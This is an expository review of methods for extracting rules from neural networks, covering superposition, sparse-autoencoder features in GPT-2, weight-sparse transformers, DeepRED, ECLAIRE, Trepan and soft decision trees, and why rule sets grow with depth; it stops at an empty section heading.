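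This last result contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists autoencoders among the networks whose softmax layer is "highly explainable". The results section is probably right, because Odense's thesis limits the claim to networks trained end-to-end, where all the layers learn the final task together.

The gap in rule accuracy between the softmax layer and the hidden layers may be smaller than it looks from the raw figures. If an output unit counts as on when the network chooses its class, a rule that always answers "off" is right 90% of the time on average for ten digits. For the forty people in a face-recognition data set, it is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% to 100% for the extracted rules. The extracted rules for the digits are 98.7% accurate, so they still remove most of the errors made by always answering "off".

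The complexity scores can also mislead, because the measure divides by a maximum that depends on the number of inputs. Equal scores in different layers can therefore stand for rules of very different lengths. A score of 0.1 means about 6 flat conditions for a unit with 25 inputs and about 8,000 for one with 128. For a unit with 128 inputs, the softmax layer's average score of 0.087 corresponds to about 2,500 flat conditions, or to one M-of-N rule with about a dozen inputs. This is consistent with Odense's remark that a dozen inputs are often enough.

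Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, but their results only support a conclusion about M-of-N rules with one cut-off per unit. These rules could not describe some units accurately, however long the rules became. Odense expects that dividing activations into more than two levels would make the rules more accurate but longer. A good rule for a unit in a later layer only describes that unit in terms of the units below it, which may have no recognizable meaning. A short rule of this kind therefore doesn't refute Frosst and Hinton's point about the middle layers, which concerns meaningful causes and effects.

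### More features than units

Superposition is one possible reason single units respond to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues use the term for a network that represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions, which in a hidden layer are its units. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and these directions have to overlap when there are more features than units.

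The smallest example has two features, x1 and x2, and one hidden unit. Both features are 0 when absent and positive when present. The hidden unit computes h = x1 − x2, and the network reconstructs x1 as ReLU(h) and x2 as ReLU(−h). If only x1 is present, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network correctly reconstructs (0.8, 0). If only x2 is present, at 0.8, then h is −0.8 and the network correctly reconstructs (0, 0.8). But if both are 1, they cancel out, and the network reconstructs (0, 0).

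How well one unit can store two features depends on how often the features occur together. If the features are independent and each is present in half of all cases, both are present in a quarter of cases. If each is present in 5% of cases, both are present in only one case in 400, so storing them in the same unit rarely causes problems.

The unit h is above 0 exactly when x1 is above x2, a comparison that rules with fixed cut-offs can only approximate with a staircase-shaped boundary. The simpler rule "IF x1 is present, THEN h is above 0" fails when x2 is present and at least as strong. If an extraction method treats h as on above 0 and off otherwise, it can't distinguish "x2 is present" from "nothing is present", because both count as off.

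Elhage and colleagues found that how a network stores five features in two hidden units depends on how rare the features are. When the features are always present, the network represents the two most important ones in one dimension each and leaves out the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four of them as two opposing pairs. At 90%, it stores all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

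Suppose the directions in the pentagon all have length 1 and the first points along hidden unit 1. Then the five features, present one at a time at full strength, give unit 1 activations of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The unit is above 0 for features 1, 2 and 5, which may be unrelated, but not in every combination. If features 2 and 3 are both present, for example, their contributions sum to −0.5 and the unit is below 0. The right combination of both units picks out a single feature much more cleanly. The sum 0.31·h1 + 0.95·h2 is 1 when only feature 2 is present and at most 0.31 when only one of the others is, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates these cases.

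Superposition in these examples does not require depth, since each network has a single hidden layer with one or two units. It depends on having more features than units, on features being rare, and on a nonlinear activation function at the output, which can remove small amounts of interference. The same network with linear outputs shows no superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses a later version of the model that treats all features as equally important. In that version too, directions have to overlap once the represented features outnumber the hidden dimensions.

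A deep network might still have more superposition than a shallow one if its layers have to carry more intermediate results, but these models don't test that. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They show that superposition can occur under fairly natural conditions, but leave open how much of the difficulty it explains in a given trained network.

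### Rules over learned features

If the meaningful parts of a network are directions, rules might be shorter when their conditions refer to directions instead of units. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives some theoretical support for this. It presents an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, provided that the tree's intermediate steps correspond to directions in the network's internal representation. The algorithm is fast because it uses the network's internals as well as its outputs. The guarantee depends on the assumption about directions, so the practical problem is to find suitable directions in networks that people use.

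The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns many directions, called features, and represents each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers can then see which features are active, but to find out what a feature means, they usually have to read passages of text that activate it and guess what the passages have in common.

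Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) replace the guess with rules in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They worked with GPT-2 small, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It alternates feed-forward layers with attention layers, whose components (heads) bring in information from earlier words. The rules describe when a feature in an attention head's output is active, in terms of features in the head's input.

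The basic form is a skip-gram rule, which requires one feature at the current word and another somewhere earlier. For example, a feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. Friedman and colleagues find such rules by calculating from the weights how strongly each earlier feature promotes the output feature, and how strongly each feature at the current word attends to each earlier feature. The input dictionary's 24,576 features make about 604 million possible pairs, so they keep only the 100 earlier features that promote the output most, pair each with the 100 current features that attend to it most, and rank the resulting 10,000 pairs. They describe the output feature as an OR of the best pairs, which is a flat rule set whose conditions are learned features.

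Most features can be described well with about 100 skip-gram rules each, which is much more manageable than a list of individual activations. Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features for each attention head, using 2 billion words and word fragments. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 100 rules for every feature would still come to about 29 million rules. This total excludes the feed-forward layers, which the method leaves out.

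Skip-gram rules also leave out exceptions. One first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", apparently marking the end of a web address, but "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses it. Passages that activate the feature don't reveal this exception, because it occurs only in passages that don't activate it. Such absence rules affect over a quarter of first-layer features according to the paper's abstract, and over a third according to its introduction. They become more common in higher layers. Some features also depend on how often a word has occurred, which no single pair can express.

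Friedman and colleagues used a fairly easy test of the rules, comparing the passages that activated a feature most strongly with random passages in which it was inactive. They acknowledge that an overly broad rule can still score well, because random passages rarely resemble the active ones.

Features in higher layers needed more rules and had worse scores. Depth may make units harder to describe, but each layer's rules also depend on the dictionary for that layer's input, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries may be the cause. Higher layers also have more absence rules, which the skip-gram descriptions ignore. Separating these causes would require comparing layers using dictionaries of equal quality and the same set of rule types.

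### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can also train a network so that its units are easier to describe, instead of searching for better units in a finished network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be 0 by keeping only the largest weights in every part of the network after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, and a rule describing it needs only a few inputs.

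The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. The circuit for each task was the smallest set of units found that could still do the task when the activations of all other units were fixed at their average. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. The dense and sparse models do similar things on these tasks, so most of this difference is in representation complexity rather than function complexity.

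One task is to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A flat rule set for this task needs two short rules. The sparse model's complete circuit for it has 12 nodes (units, or points where units read and write information) and 9 connections. In the first layer, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the position where the model predicts the closing mark. A computation in a deep network can therefore have a short description.

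In another circuit, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and stores the nesting depth as the strength of an activation, which it uses to close nested lists correctly. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. They were right, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A rule that recorded only whether the unit was on would have given no reason to expect this error.

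In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they examined because they looked simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day to understand. For comparison, they cite circuits that Marks and colleagues built from sparse-autoencoder features, which had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. The tasks and models were different, so this is only a rough indication that sparse training gives shorter descriptions than sparse autoencoders do.

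*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Wider layers seem to help. When Gao and colleagues widened the layers without changing their number, the models had a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, as one would expect if a shortage of units forces features to share them. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

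A sparse model is also a different network from the one people usually want to explain, so Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with an existing dense model, adding "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In a pair of four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on another task had a weaker effect, and Gao and colleagues call both results preliminary.

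## Why rules grow when they are merged across layers

A network can need a long description even when the rules for each unit are short. Substituting each layer's definitions into the rules above it can turn a handful of rules into thousands, and DeepRED failed most often at this step.

### How DeepRED works

DeepRED extends CRED, Sato and Tsukimoto's method for networks with one hidden layer. Both rely on C4.5, a standard program that learns a decision tree from examples. Zilke and colleagues extract rules for one output class at a time:

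1. Run the training examples through the network and record every unit's activation.
2. Learn a tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. Each path to the class is a rule, such as "IF h2 > 0.5 AND h1 ≤ 0.6, THEN class 1".
3. For every different condition in these rules, learn a new tree that predicts from the activations one layer down whether the condition holds.
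4. Repeat this until all the conditions are about inputs.
5. Starting from the output, replace each condition with the rules that define it. After each round, delete rules that can never fire (x1 < 0.1 AND x1 > 0.2) and conditions that add nothing (x1 > 0.4 next to x1 > 0.5).

Suppose that h2 > 0.5 holds under any of three rules about the inputs, and h1 ≤ 0.6 under either of two. The rule in step 2 requires both conditions, and any of the three input rules can be combined with either of the two. One rule about the hidden layer therefore becomes six rules about the inputs.

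If a rule has k conditions and each condition is replaced by r rules of c conditions, the result is r^k rules with kc conditions each. The exponent is the number of conditions, which also grows with every layer. Suppose r = c = 2 and the output starts with two rules of two conditions. The first substitution turns each rule into 2² = 4 rules of four conditions, for a total of 8 rules. The next turns each of those into 2⁴ = 16 rules of eight conditions, for a total of 128.

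| Layers of rules merged | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 128 | 8 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 16 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 | 32 |

A network with two hidden layers needs three layers of rules, one each for the first hidden layer, the second hidden layer and the output.

The first four rows match the flat rule counts for parity on 2, 4, 8 and 16 inputs because XOR and its negation each take two rules of two conditions. For parity, the growth is therefore unavoidable in any flat rule set. For other functions, many of the merged rules may be impossible or unnecessary, and the count depends on how many of them the method deletes. If each condition has only one definition (r = 1), the number of rules doesn't grow, however many layers there are.

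### How errors build up

Errors can accumulate even when the number of rules doesn't grow. DeepRED learns each tree from the network's real activations, but once the rules are merged, the upper trees rely on the lower trees' approximations. Zilke's thesis *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced DeepRED, quotes Thrun's 1995 warning that approximate methods can suffer from "cumulative errors".

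How much mistakes accumulate depends on the function. Suppose a network computes parity on eight inputs with seven XORs, and the rules for each XOR are right 98% of the time, with independent mistakes. The final answer is wrong whenever an odd number of XORs are wrong, which happens in about 12% of cases. If the seven steps were ANDs, the final answer would be wrong in only about 2.4% of cases with random inputs. A mistake low in a tree of ANDs usually doesn't change the final answer, because some other input is off anyway.

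Attempts to limit growth tend to make the errors worse. C4.5 can stop splitting earlier, for example when 92% rather than 99% of the remaining examples belong to one class. This produces fewer, shorter rules, but each describes its unit less accurately.

### Five networks and 141 runs

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks, varying how early C4.5 stopped, how much training data it used and whether they removed inputs beforehand. They ended any run that needed more than 24 hours or 10,000 megabytes of memory.

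| Task | Inputs | Units in hidden layers | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), zeros against the rest | 784 | 10, 5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| One letter against the rest | 16 | 40, 30 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Artificial I | 5 | 10, 5 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial II | 5 | 10, 5 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Parity | 8 | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

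Of the 141 runs, 65 (46%) failed, all on networks with two hidden layers. Zilke and colleagues call these networks deep, but they are shallow by Hailesilassie's definition. The only network with more than two hidden layers was the parity network, and every run on it finished.

Merging was the main obstacle. Zilke found that all 54 runs that exceeded the memory limit did so while merging rules, usually those of the first two layers. Most of the runs that timed out were still learning trees from large training sets.

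One MNIST run did finish extracting rules, but it produced so many (275,104) that it ran out of time while measuring their fidelity. It had used only a tenth of the training data, or about 1,200 examples. DeepRED's merged rules are mutually exclusive, so each example can match at most one rule, and all the examples together can match at most about 1,200. More than 99% of the rules must therefore be combinations of conditions that merging generated but that none of these examples met.

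In another MNIST run, DeepRED produced rules with 120,426 conditions and a fidelity of about 94%. Zilke's black-box baseline, C4.5 trained directly on the network's outputs, reached about the same fidelity with eight conditions. The length of DeepRED's rules in this case therefore came from the method rather than from the function the network had learned.

Removing inputs before extraction helped considerably. The technique, taken from an earlier method called RxREN, disconnects the least important inputs as long as the network's accuracy doesn't drop by more than a set limit, here 5% or 10%. In a preliminary test on MNIST, removing 204 of the 784 pixels raised the network's error on test images only from 4.7% to 5.0%. Of 13 groups of runs that differed only in whether and how far inputs were removed, eight produced rules only with removal, and all four MNIST runs that finished had used it.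 Removing inputs can also reduce fidelity. The 10% limit gave the best fidelity on the first artificial dataset but much worse fidelity on MNIST. Since the technique doesn't change the number of layers, its success suggests that having many inputs is part of the problem.

The two artificial datasets are useful to compare because their networks have the same layers and two of the three rules that define the classes are the same. The third rule in Artificial I contains comparisons between continuous inputs (x3 > x4 and x4 > x5), which trees can only approximate, while in Artificial II it is x5 > 0.8. On Artificial I, DeepRED found four rules with 12 conditions in total and a fidelity of about 93%, while a comparable tree trained on the network's answers needed 35 rules and 265 conditions to reach about 92%. On Artificial II, the tree was shorter than DeepRED's rules and had higher fidelity.

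The removal of inputs is a simpler explanation for at least part of DeepRED's result on Artificial I than the one Zilke and colleagues give. They suggest that DeepRED could exploit the network's inner structure in Artificial I, but that this structure somehow hindered it in Artificial II. According to the thesis, DeepRED's four rules for Artificial I don't mention x4 or x5 because the technique for removing inputs had already discarded them. DeepRED therefore left out the difficult comparisons rather than finding a compact way to express them. The baseline didn't have this step, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hidden layers contributed. Depth also can't explain why DeepRED did better on one dataset than on the other, because both networks have two hidden layers of the same sizes.

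### When layers make extraction easier

Parity gives much stronger evidence that hidden layers can help. Zilke and colleagues gave DeepRED 150 of the 256 possible inputs and tested its rules on the remaining 106. With all 150, it recovered the function exactly in 128 rules, the fewest possible for a flat rule set. C4.5 received the same inputs and the network's answers, and never did better than chance.

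A decision tree is built from tests that separate the classes, but no single input does this for parity. Whether x1 is 0 or 1, half of the cases are odd. The tree would need all 256 inputs in its training data to get every case right. The hand-built network only combines two values at a time. For each XOR, one hidden unit is on when both values are 1, another is on when both are 0, and a unit in the next layer is on when both of these hidden units are off. C4.5 can learn each step from the four combinations of two values, and almost any reasonably large sample contains all four.

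For parity on four inputs, DeepRED can need as few as four of the 16 cases, such as 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110. Across these cases, the first two digits take all four possible combinations, as do the last two digits and the XORs of the two pairs, so DeepRED can learn every step.

This success depends on how the weights are arranged. The hand-built network has few connections, and its units correspond to sensible steps. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, could not repeat the success on fully connected networks with the same layer sizes that were trained on examples. Most of the logic in these networks lay between the inputs and the first hidden layer, and the rules for that layer depended on most of the inputs. On unseen cases, the rules were never right more than half the time, and they got worse with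 more data. Trees tend to give a new case the same answer as similar training cases, but changing any single input reverses the parity.

González and colleagues give few figures for these preliminary experiments, but in their main experiments a network with three hidden layers learned parity perfectly, and the rules extracted from part of the data again did no better than chance. The trained network and the hand-built one compute the same function, so the function's complexity can't explain why extraction succeeded on the hand-built network and failed on the trained one. Greater depth can't explain the failure either, because the trained network was shallower. Extraction probably failed because the trained network's representation doesn't divide the problem into steps that small trees can learn.

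### Retraining the network

González and colleagues tried to give trained networks a more suitable representation without changing what they compute. One of their methods removes connections one at a time and retrains the network after each removal. If accuracy recovers to within one percentage point of its original level, the connection stays removed. The other, polarization, adds a penalty during retraining that pushes activations towards −1 or 1, so treating a unit as on or off loses less information.

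They tested both methods on 20 Boolean functions, including parity. Another of these functions is true when x1, x3 and x5 are all on, or when x2 is on and x0, x3, x4 and x5 are all off. This takes two flat rules with eight conditions in total. DeepRED extracted rules with 43 conditions across four layers from the original network for this function. After polarization and the removal of connections, the rules had 16 conditions, and substituting them back gives exactly the original two rules.

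Sparser networks gave simpler intermediate rules overall. When DeepRED learned from only a quarter of the possible inputs, removing connections made its rules more accurate on 16 of the 20 functions than a tree trained directly on the inputs and answers. Without retraining, DeepRED had no significant advantage over the tree, so the hidden layers of an ordinary trained network helped it little here.

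Removing connections forced the remaining units to carry more information, and their activations spread out over the range instead of gathering at its ends. DeepRED's accuracy then fell sharply if it could use only one cut-off per unit. Adding polarization solved this problem but reduced the number of connections that could be removed.

Rules from a retrained network can still be faithful to the original function, but they describe different internal steps, so they don't show how the original network reached its answers. González and colleagues also checked accuracy on every possible input while retraining, which is feasible for functions of up to 14 binary inputs but not for images. Retraining also did not make parity extractable, although that problem had motivated the work.

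### ECLAIRE: replacing whole rules

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication by replacing whole rules instead of individual conditions. Their method, ECLAIRE, takes each hidden layer separately and learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activations. For each rule, it then learns a single tree that predicts directly from the inputs whether all the rule's conditions hold.

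Suppose a rule has eight conditions. DeepRED would look for definitions of each condition and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 rules if each condition has two definitions. ECLAIRE learns a single tree to predict when all eight conditions hold at the same time, and that tree may need perhaps a dozen paths. Rules from different trees are added together, not multiplied. With the tree-learning program C5.0, a successor to C4.5, running time grows at most in proportion to d·N³·m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of examples and m the largest number of units in a layer. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly doubles the time. This limit on running time doesn't guarantee any particular fidelity.

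Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that also uses C5.0 and with a C5.0 tree trained on the network's outputs. Each cell gives the average fidelity and the average number of rules.

| Task | Hidden layers | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Tree on network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two of ten inputs | 3 | 88.1%, 9,150 | 91.4%, 87 | 53%, 1 |
| Breast cancer, MB-ER | 2 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.7%, 48 | 93%, 22 |
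| Breast cancer, MB-HIST | 2 | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 30 | 89.3%, 13 |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 3 | 81%, 5,143 | 87.4%, 396 | 85.4%, 58 |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 5 | 86.4%, 263 | 94.6%, 1,485 | 94.1%, 151 |
| 26 letters | 2 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 1,219 | 60.3%, 468 |

ECLAIRE matched or beat DeepRED's fidelity on every task, usually with far fewer rules. The exception was MiniBooNE, where DeepRED's rule set was small because its trees had to stop splitting very early for the run to finish within six hours.

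The size of DeepRED's rule sets also varied widely when the training data changed. For XOR, the standard deviation was about 16,000 rules, well above the mean. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication, since ECLAIRE's results varied much less, rather than to some trained networks happening to be more interpretable than others, as Shams and colleagues had suggested. The multiplication is a plausible cause because it magnifies small differences between trees. A rule with eight conditions becomes 256 rules if each condition has two definitions, but 6,561 if each has three.

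The comparison with the black-box tree is less favourable to ECLAIRE. The hidden layers made a large difference only on XOR. On the four cancer and physics tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most two percentage points higher, and it needed two to ten times as many rules. On letters, the tree did better. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 classes, each rule has too few examples that satisfy it for C5.0 to learn when the rule applies. When they let ECLAIRE treat the inputs as an additional layer, fidelity on this task rose to 64.7%. DeepRED's fidelity of 4.1% is about what guessing would achieve, even though the network has only two hidden layers.

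ECLAIRE avoids the growth caused by merging by not describing how one layer leads to the next. It uses the hidden layers as different views of the same examples, which can help it find good rules, but the result contains no intermediate concepts. The final rules can also overlap and contradict each other, so a majority vote decides the answer and a reader can't rely on a single rule. Rule sets still grow with the network and the data, though using half the training examples roughly halved their size and lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point.

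### Keeping the rules layered

Another way to avoid the growth is to leave the rules unmerged. DeepRED already has a layered rule set before its last step. For parity, such a set needs only 28 conditions, while the flat one needs 1,024. Zilke considered a version that would keep this structure but left it for later work, partly because it would have to keep some redundant rules and partly because nested rules become harder to understand with each layer.

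In *Deep Logic Networks*, Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2018) keep the layers separate by using "confidence rules". Each hidden unit has one rule, with a confidence value that indicates the rule's strength. To find the rule, their algorithm starts with every input that has a nonzero weight, negating those whose weights are negative. It sets the confidence to the average absolute weight of these inputs, drops any input whose absolute weight is at most half the confidence, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

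Craven's five-input unit, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, shows what this does. The average size of the four nonzero weights is 4.5, and none of them is small enough to drop, so the rule is:

4.5: unit ↔ x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND NOT x5

Tran and d'Avila Garcez evaluate this rule by adding up the values of the plain conditions, subtracting those of the negated ones and multiplying the result by the confidence. The rule is therefore a simplified set of weights, in which 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 have become 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0 and −4.5. It would be wrong as ordinary logic, since x1 and x2 are enough to turn the unit on when x5 is off.

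The method is fast because it needs only the weights and doesn't search through combinations of inputs. It also loses very little when applied to a single layer. Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained one classifier on the outputs of 500 hidden units and another on the outputs of the corresponding rules. Both were about 98.5% accurate on MNIST.

The rules lost much more accuracy when they replaced the whole network. Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained 155 networks on MNIST with hidden layers of 500 and 1,000 units, and passed each layer's results to the rules for the next. The rules' accuracy was on average 15.3% below the networks'. Using the rules' accuracy to decide when to stop training reduced the gap to 9.3%. They attribute the loss partly to errors compounding from layer to layer, which fits the calculation for parity. However, the single-layer test was easier because the separate classifier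 could learn to compensate for errors in the rules, so the difference can't all be due to the extra layer.

The number of confidence rules grows no faster than the number of units in the network, but it can still be large. The MNIST networks have 1,500 rules for the hidden units, many of which may have hundreds of conditions, and another 10,000 linking the second hidden layer to the ten digits. The method is also designed for deep belief networks, which are trained one layer at a time. Tran and d'Avila Garcez omit the usual final stage, in which all the layers are trained together, because it can destroy the separation between layers that their method depends on.

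### Networks that are formulas

Approximation becomes unnecessary if every unit is a logical operation to begin with. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks whose weights end up as −1, 0 or 1 and whose biases are whole numbers. The activation function leaves net inputs between 0 and 1 unchanged and cuts off anything outside that range. A unit of this kind can compute an operation of Łukasiewicz logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1. With two inputs x and y, both with a weight of 1, there are two useful cases:

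- A bias of −1 gives max(0, x + y − 1), which is Łukasiewicz AND.
- A bias of 0 gives min(1, x + y), which is Łukasiewicz OR.

When the inputs are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary AND and OR. If all units are of this type, the network can be read as a layered formula with perfect fidelity, without trees or substitution.

Whole-number weights alone don't guarantee this. A unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 is on when at least two of its three binary inputs are on, which is neither an AND nor an OR. For such a unit, Leandro's procedure tries to split it into two-input units and uses the closest approximation if no exact split exists.

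Leandro extends the approach to deeper networks by adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The unit that performs the addition has two inputs with weights of 1, so it must be an AND if its bias is −1 and an OR if its bias is 0. This holds at any depth, but only for the units that join the two paths. The units inside each layer still have to learn suitable weights during training, which is not guaranteed.

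The restrictions have so far hurt performance. On six small datasets, the version with residual connections had mean accuracies between 57% and 71%. On one of these, breast cancer, its weights never settled on whole numbers in ten attempts. Only one formula in the experiments needed no approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots by their features, and it labels a robot positive if it has neither a particular body shape nor a particular jacket colour. The formula was 97.2% accurate, but the average accuracy over ten training runs was 71.4%.

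Even this success provides little evidence about depth, because the network had a single residual block. The joining unit also received two identical signals, so it computed "y AND y", which equals y. Leandro also presents a heart-disease formula with five inputs and 85% accuracy, found with a different training method. But the results table lists 60% accuracy for all ten runs of that method, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

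## Black-box extraction and what is provably hard

Black-box extraction ignores a network's internals, so it doesn't have to describe hidden units or merge rules from different layers. Hailesilassie therefore claimed that it is "not affected by the number of hidden layers" and recommended it for deep networks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also consider black-box imitation the most suitable approach to deep networks, but they warn that an imitation may explain a network incompletely or inaccurately.

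Hailesilassie's claim has to be true in one respect. The shallow and the deep parity network with eight inputs give the same answer to every query, so a black-box method that sends both the same queries will extract the same rules from both. The rules therefore contain no information about the hidden layers and can't show which network they came from. But trained networks of different depths usually compute different functions too, and the number of queries and rules a method needs depends on the function.

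### How Trepan builds a tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treat extraction as a learning problem in which the learner can put questions to the network. Ordinary tree-learning programs such as C4.5 have a fixed supply of examples, which shrinks with every branching. After four even splits, 1,000 examples have dwindled to about 60 per branch, and the program has to choose its next test from those. Trepan can make up new cases and have the network classify them. It works as follows:

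1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Choose the leaf (end of a branch) where another test could raise fidelity most. The score is the share of all cases that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that receives 10% of cases and is wrong on half of them scores 0.05, so it comes before one that receives 40% and is wrong on a tenth (0.04).
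3. Gather at least 1,000 cases that reach this leaf. Where training examples run short, generate more by drawing a random value for each input from its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests higher up the branch.
4. Find the test on a single input that best separates the network's answers. Then try to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, either keeping the required number M or raising it by 1. The result is an M-of-N test.
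5. Split the leaf and return to step 2. A leaf needs no further test once Trepan is 95% confident that at least 95% of its cases have the same answer. The tree can have at most 15 tests.

Craven's five-input unit, which is on if x1 and at least 2 of x2, x3 and NOT x5 hold, illustrates step 4. Trepan scores tests by their gain ratio, which is the information gain divided by the information needed to specify which branch a case takes. If each input is 0 or 1 equally often, x1 is the best single test, with a ratio of 0.31. Also requiring x2 raises the ratio to 0.37, and requiring x3 as well raises it to 0.54. Adding NOT x5 but still requiring only three conditions gives "at least 3 of x1, x2, x3, NOT x5", with a ratio of 0.65, and no further addition raises it. This test is wrong only when x1 is off and the other three conditions hold. Trepan corrects this by testing x1 next, so the finished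 tree describes the unit exactly with two tests.

### How well the trees matched their networks

Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan with C4.5 trees learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests in Trepan's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
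| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 tests, while Trepan's had ten tests containing 36 conditions in total.

The promoter result shows that an accurate tree can describe its network poorly. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, although their accuracies differed by only three percentage points. With two classes, the tree must have misclassified about 8.7% of cases that the network got right and correctly classified about 5.7% that the network got wrong. Since the network erred on 9.4% of cases, the tree reproduced only about 40% of its errors.

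Craven reports in his thesis that larger trees hardly improved fidelity on the promoter task. He attributes this to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 inputs, which a tree can't express concisely. This is again the problem of many weak regularities, and it arose in networks with at most one hidden layer. No network in the paper had more than one, so the experiments don't test whether Trepan works equally well at any depth.

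Queries can also mislead the learner. On a telephone task in the thesis, Trepan reached a fidelity of 89.3% with generated cases but over 95% without them. The inputs depended strongly on one another, and the generated cases did not preserve those dependencies, so Trepan was probably learning how the network responds to unrealistic cases.

### Soft decision trees

The tree that Frosst and Hinton proposed as an alternative to explaining hidden units has a different kind of test. Each test has a weight for every input and a bias, like a unit in a network, and calculates the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

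p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(w·x + b)))

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, b is the bias, and a larger β makes the decision sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. The tree classifies a case using the leaf that the case is most likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton fix the tree's size in advance and train all its weights together, whereas Trepan adds one test at a time.

On MNIST, a tree with eight levels of tests reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the correct labels alone. Frosst and Hinton then trained a tree on a combination of the correct labels and the predictions of a network with three hidden layers, which was 99.21% accurate. The tree's accuracy rose to 96.76%, about halfway to the network's, but it still made about four times as many errors as the network. They don't report fidelity, but it must lie between 96.0% and 97.6%, because the tree and the network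 must disagree on at least the difference between their accuracies and agree wherever both are right.

Training on network predictions also made trees more accurate on two other datasets, raising accuracy from 78.6% to 80.6% at predicting the outcome of the board game Connect Four and from 78% to 81% at recognizing letters. But the networks used to train the letter tree had a combined accuracy of 95.9%, so the tree's fidelity to them was at most about 85%.

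These trees are also much harder to read than Trepan's. A path through the MNIST tree has eight tests, each with 784 weights, so a complete explanation of one answer contains 6,272 weights. Frosst and Hinton show the weights as images, which can make them understandable. In a small MNIST tree, one test separates 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where closing the gaps in a 3 would make an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the first test separates games played at the edges of the board from those played in the centre. For data without a spatial layout, a list of weights is much less informative.

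### Evolving rules to imitate a network

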